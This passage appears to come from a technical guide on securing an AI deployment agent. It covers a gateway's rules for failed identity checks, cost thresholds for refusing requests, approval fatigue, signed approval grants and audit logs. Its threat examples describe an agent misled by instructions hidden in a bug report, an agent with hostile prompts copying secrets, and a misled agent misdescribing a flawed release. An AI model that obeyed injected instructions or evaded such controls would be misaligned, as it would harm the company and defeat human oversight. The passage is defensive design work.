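| The credential has expired | Demand fresh evidence | A renewed credential and a new signature |
| The attestation report is too old | Limit to reading and demand fresh evidence | A new report in answer to a new challenge |
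| The prompt's digest does not match | Refuse | Restoring the old prompt or approving the new one |
| A valid session asks for something outside its task | Ask a person, or refuse if the agent may never do this | A grant for this exact request |

Credentials expire routinely, and an expired one is little evidence of a problem with the agent, so the gateway can wait for a renewed one. If the issuer declines to renew it, the release does not happen. An old report is similar, but the agent has already shown that it holds a valid credential, so the gateway can let it read harmless information such as a release's progress. The gateway should treat a mismatched prompt more strictly, because an agent with hostile instructions could use read permission to copy secrets.

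The gateway should ask a person only about the last row. An engineer looking at a phone may well know whether the company wants version 4.3 released today, but she cannot tell whether an unfamiliar digest is harmless. Her approval should also not override a failed identity check, or an impostor could succeed by persuading one person. If several rows apply, the gateway should use the strictest outcome.

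Kasselman and colleagues support similar responses in AIMS. An authorization server that needs confirmation should decline the request or obtain the user's authorization. A service that receives a warning about an agent should reduce its access, end its session or evaluate the policy again.

### Refusing by default and losing availability

Strict rules will stop some good releases. Suppose a release must pass five checks, and each wrongly fails once in 500 requests because of a network fault or a late update. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

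1 − (499/500)⁵ ≈ 1%.

At 40 releases a day, the gateway would wrongly stop about one every two and a half days. Many of the stopped releases would go through once the agent renewed its credential or sent a new report.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a request is bad given the evidence, *H* the harm from accepting a bad one, and *D* the cost of refusing a good one. Refusal costs less on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which means

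*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

If a bad release would cost €500,000 and a delay €500, the gateway should refuse a release request whenever the probability that it is bad exceeds 0.1%. For a request to read a progress report, where the harm might be €1,000 and a delay would still cost €500, the threshold is 33%. The figures are invented, but they show why one missing piece of evidence can be enough to block a release but not to block reading.

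If the shop is down and delaying a repair would cost €100,000, the threshold for a release rises to about 17%, and an old attestation report might no longer justify refusal. But a gateway that relaxes its checks during emergencies gives attackers a reason to cause one. It is safer to have a separate emergency procedure in which two engineers release the repair under their own names, without the agent, and review it afterwards.

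### Human approval and fatigue

Asking a person about every uncertain request works badly at scale. NIST compares the problem to "MFA bombing", in which attackers flood someone's phone with login requests until the person accepts one. An agent that constantly asks for permission gets people into the same habit of accepting requests, even without an attacker. If the deployment agent handles 40 releases a day and makes 30 tool calls for each, approving every call means 1,200 prompts a day. Asking only about releases outside the agent's task, perhaps one in 20, reduces that to two prompts a day.

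The company can have people make most of their judgements in advance. South describes policies with fixed limits, such as a maximum budget, and systems that interrupt a person only for unusual or risky actions. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a user approves an agent's planned actions all at once. For the deployment agent, an engineer could approve the version, the tests it must pass and the order in which servers receive it. The gateway would then stop any step that departs from the plan.

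Under AIMS, the authorization server must turn the user's answer into a verifiable grant, so a click in the agent's own window is not enough. One way to do this is CIBA (Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication), which sends the question to a device the user has registered and issues a token after approval, as Otsuka and colleagues explain. Kasselman and colleagues caution that CIBA does not fit well when the need for approval arises mid-task.

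The company's system should write the approval question from the signed request. A misled agent might describe version 3.9 as an urgent security repair, whereas the system can show that it is an older version with a known flaw. The resulting grant should cover the digest of that exact request and work only once. Approval is then useful because a person may have information the gateway lacks, such as that a sale starts in an hour.

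### What a log must record

Many services log an agent's actions as if its user had performed them, which South calls a black hole for accountability. Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to identify the agent, any person it acted for, the request, the decision and the reasons for later changes in access. For the release of version 4.2, a useful record would contain the following.

| Information | Example |
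|---|---|
| Agent and session | `spiffe://example.org/agents/deploy`, session 4127 |
| Person and earlier actors | The engineer's account, no earlier actors |
| Action and target | Release version 4.2 of the shop, with the image's digest |
| Time and transaction number | 14:03:00, with a number shared by every service involved |
| Evidence about the software | Image and prompt digests, and the time of the attestation report |
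| Authority | The grant's identifier and the version of the policy |
| Decision and reason | Accepted because the request matched the task |
| Human approval | None needed |
| Later changes | Session closed at 14:09 after the release finished |

The first four rows let an investigator find the request in several systems' logs, and the next four show why the gateway accepted it. Refusals need records too, because a series of them may be the first sign of an attack. The names of earlier actors matter more here than in the gateway's decision, because an investigator may need to find which agent introduced a mistake.

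Tulshibagwale and colleagues forbid services from logging complete transaction tokens, because someone who reads the log could use them. A service can instead record a digest of the token, or its contents without the signature, after removing personal details. The log must also be tamper-evident, so that an intruder cannot delete an entry unnoticed. The gateway should keep its own log, since an intruder who controls the agent's host can write false entries in the log on that host.

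These records do not show why the agent made a request. For that, the runtime also has to save the text the model read, or at least a digest and the source of each document. If the agent released version 3.9 by mistake, an investigator could then follow the transaction number to session 4127 and find the bug report that contained the instruction.
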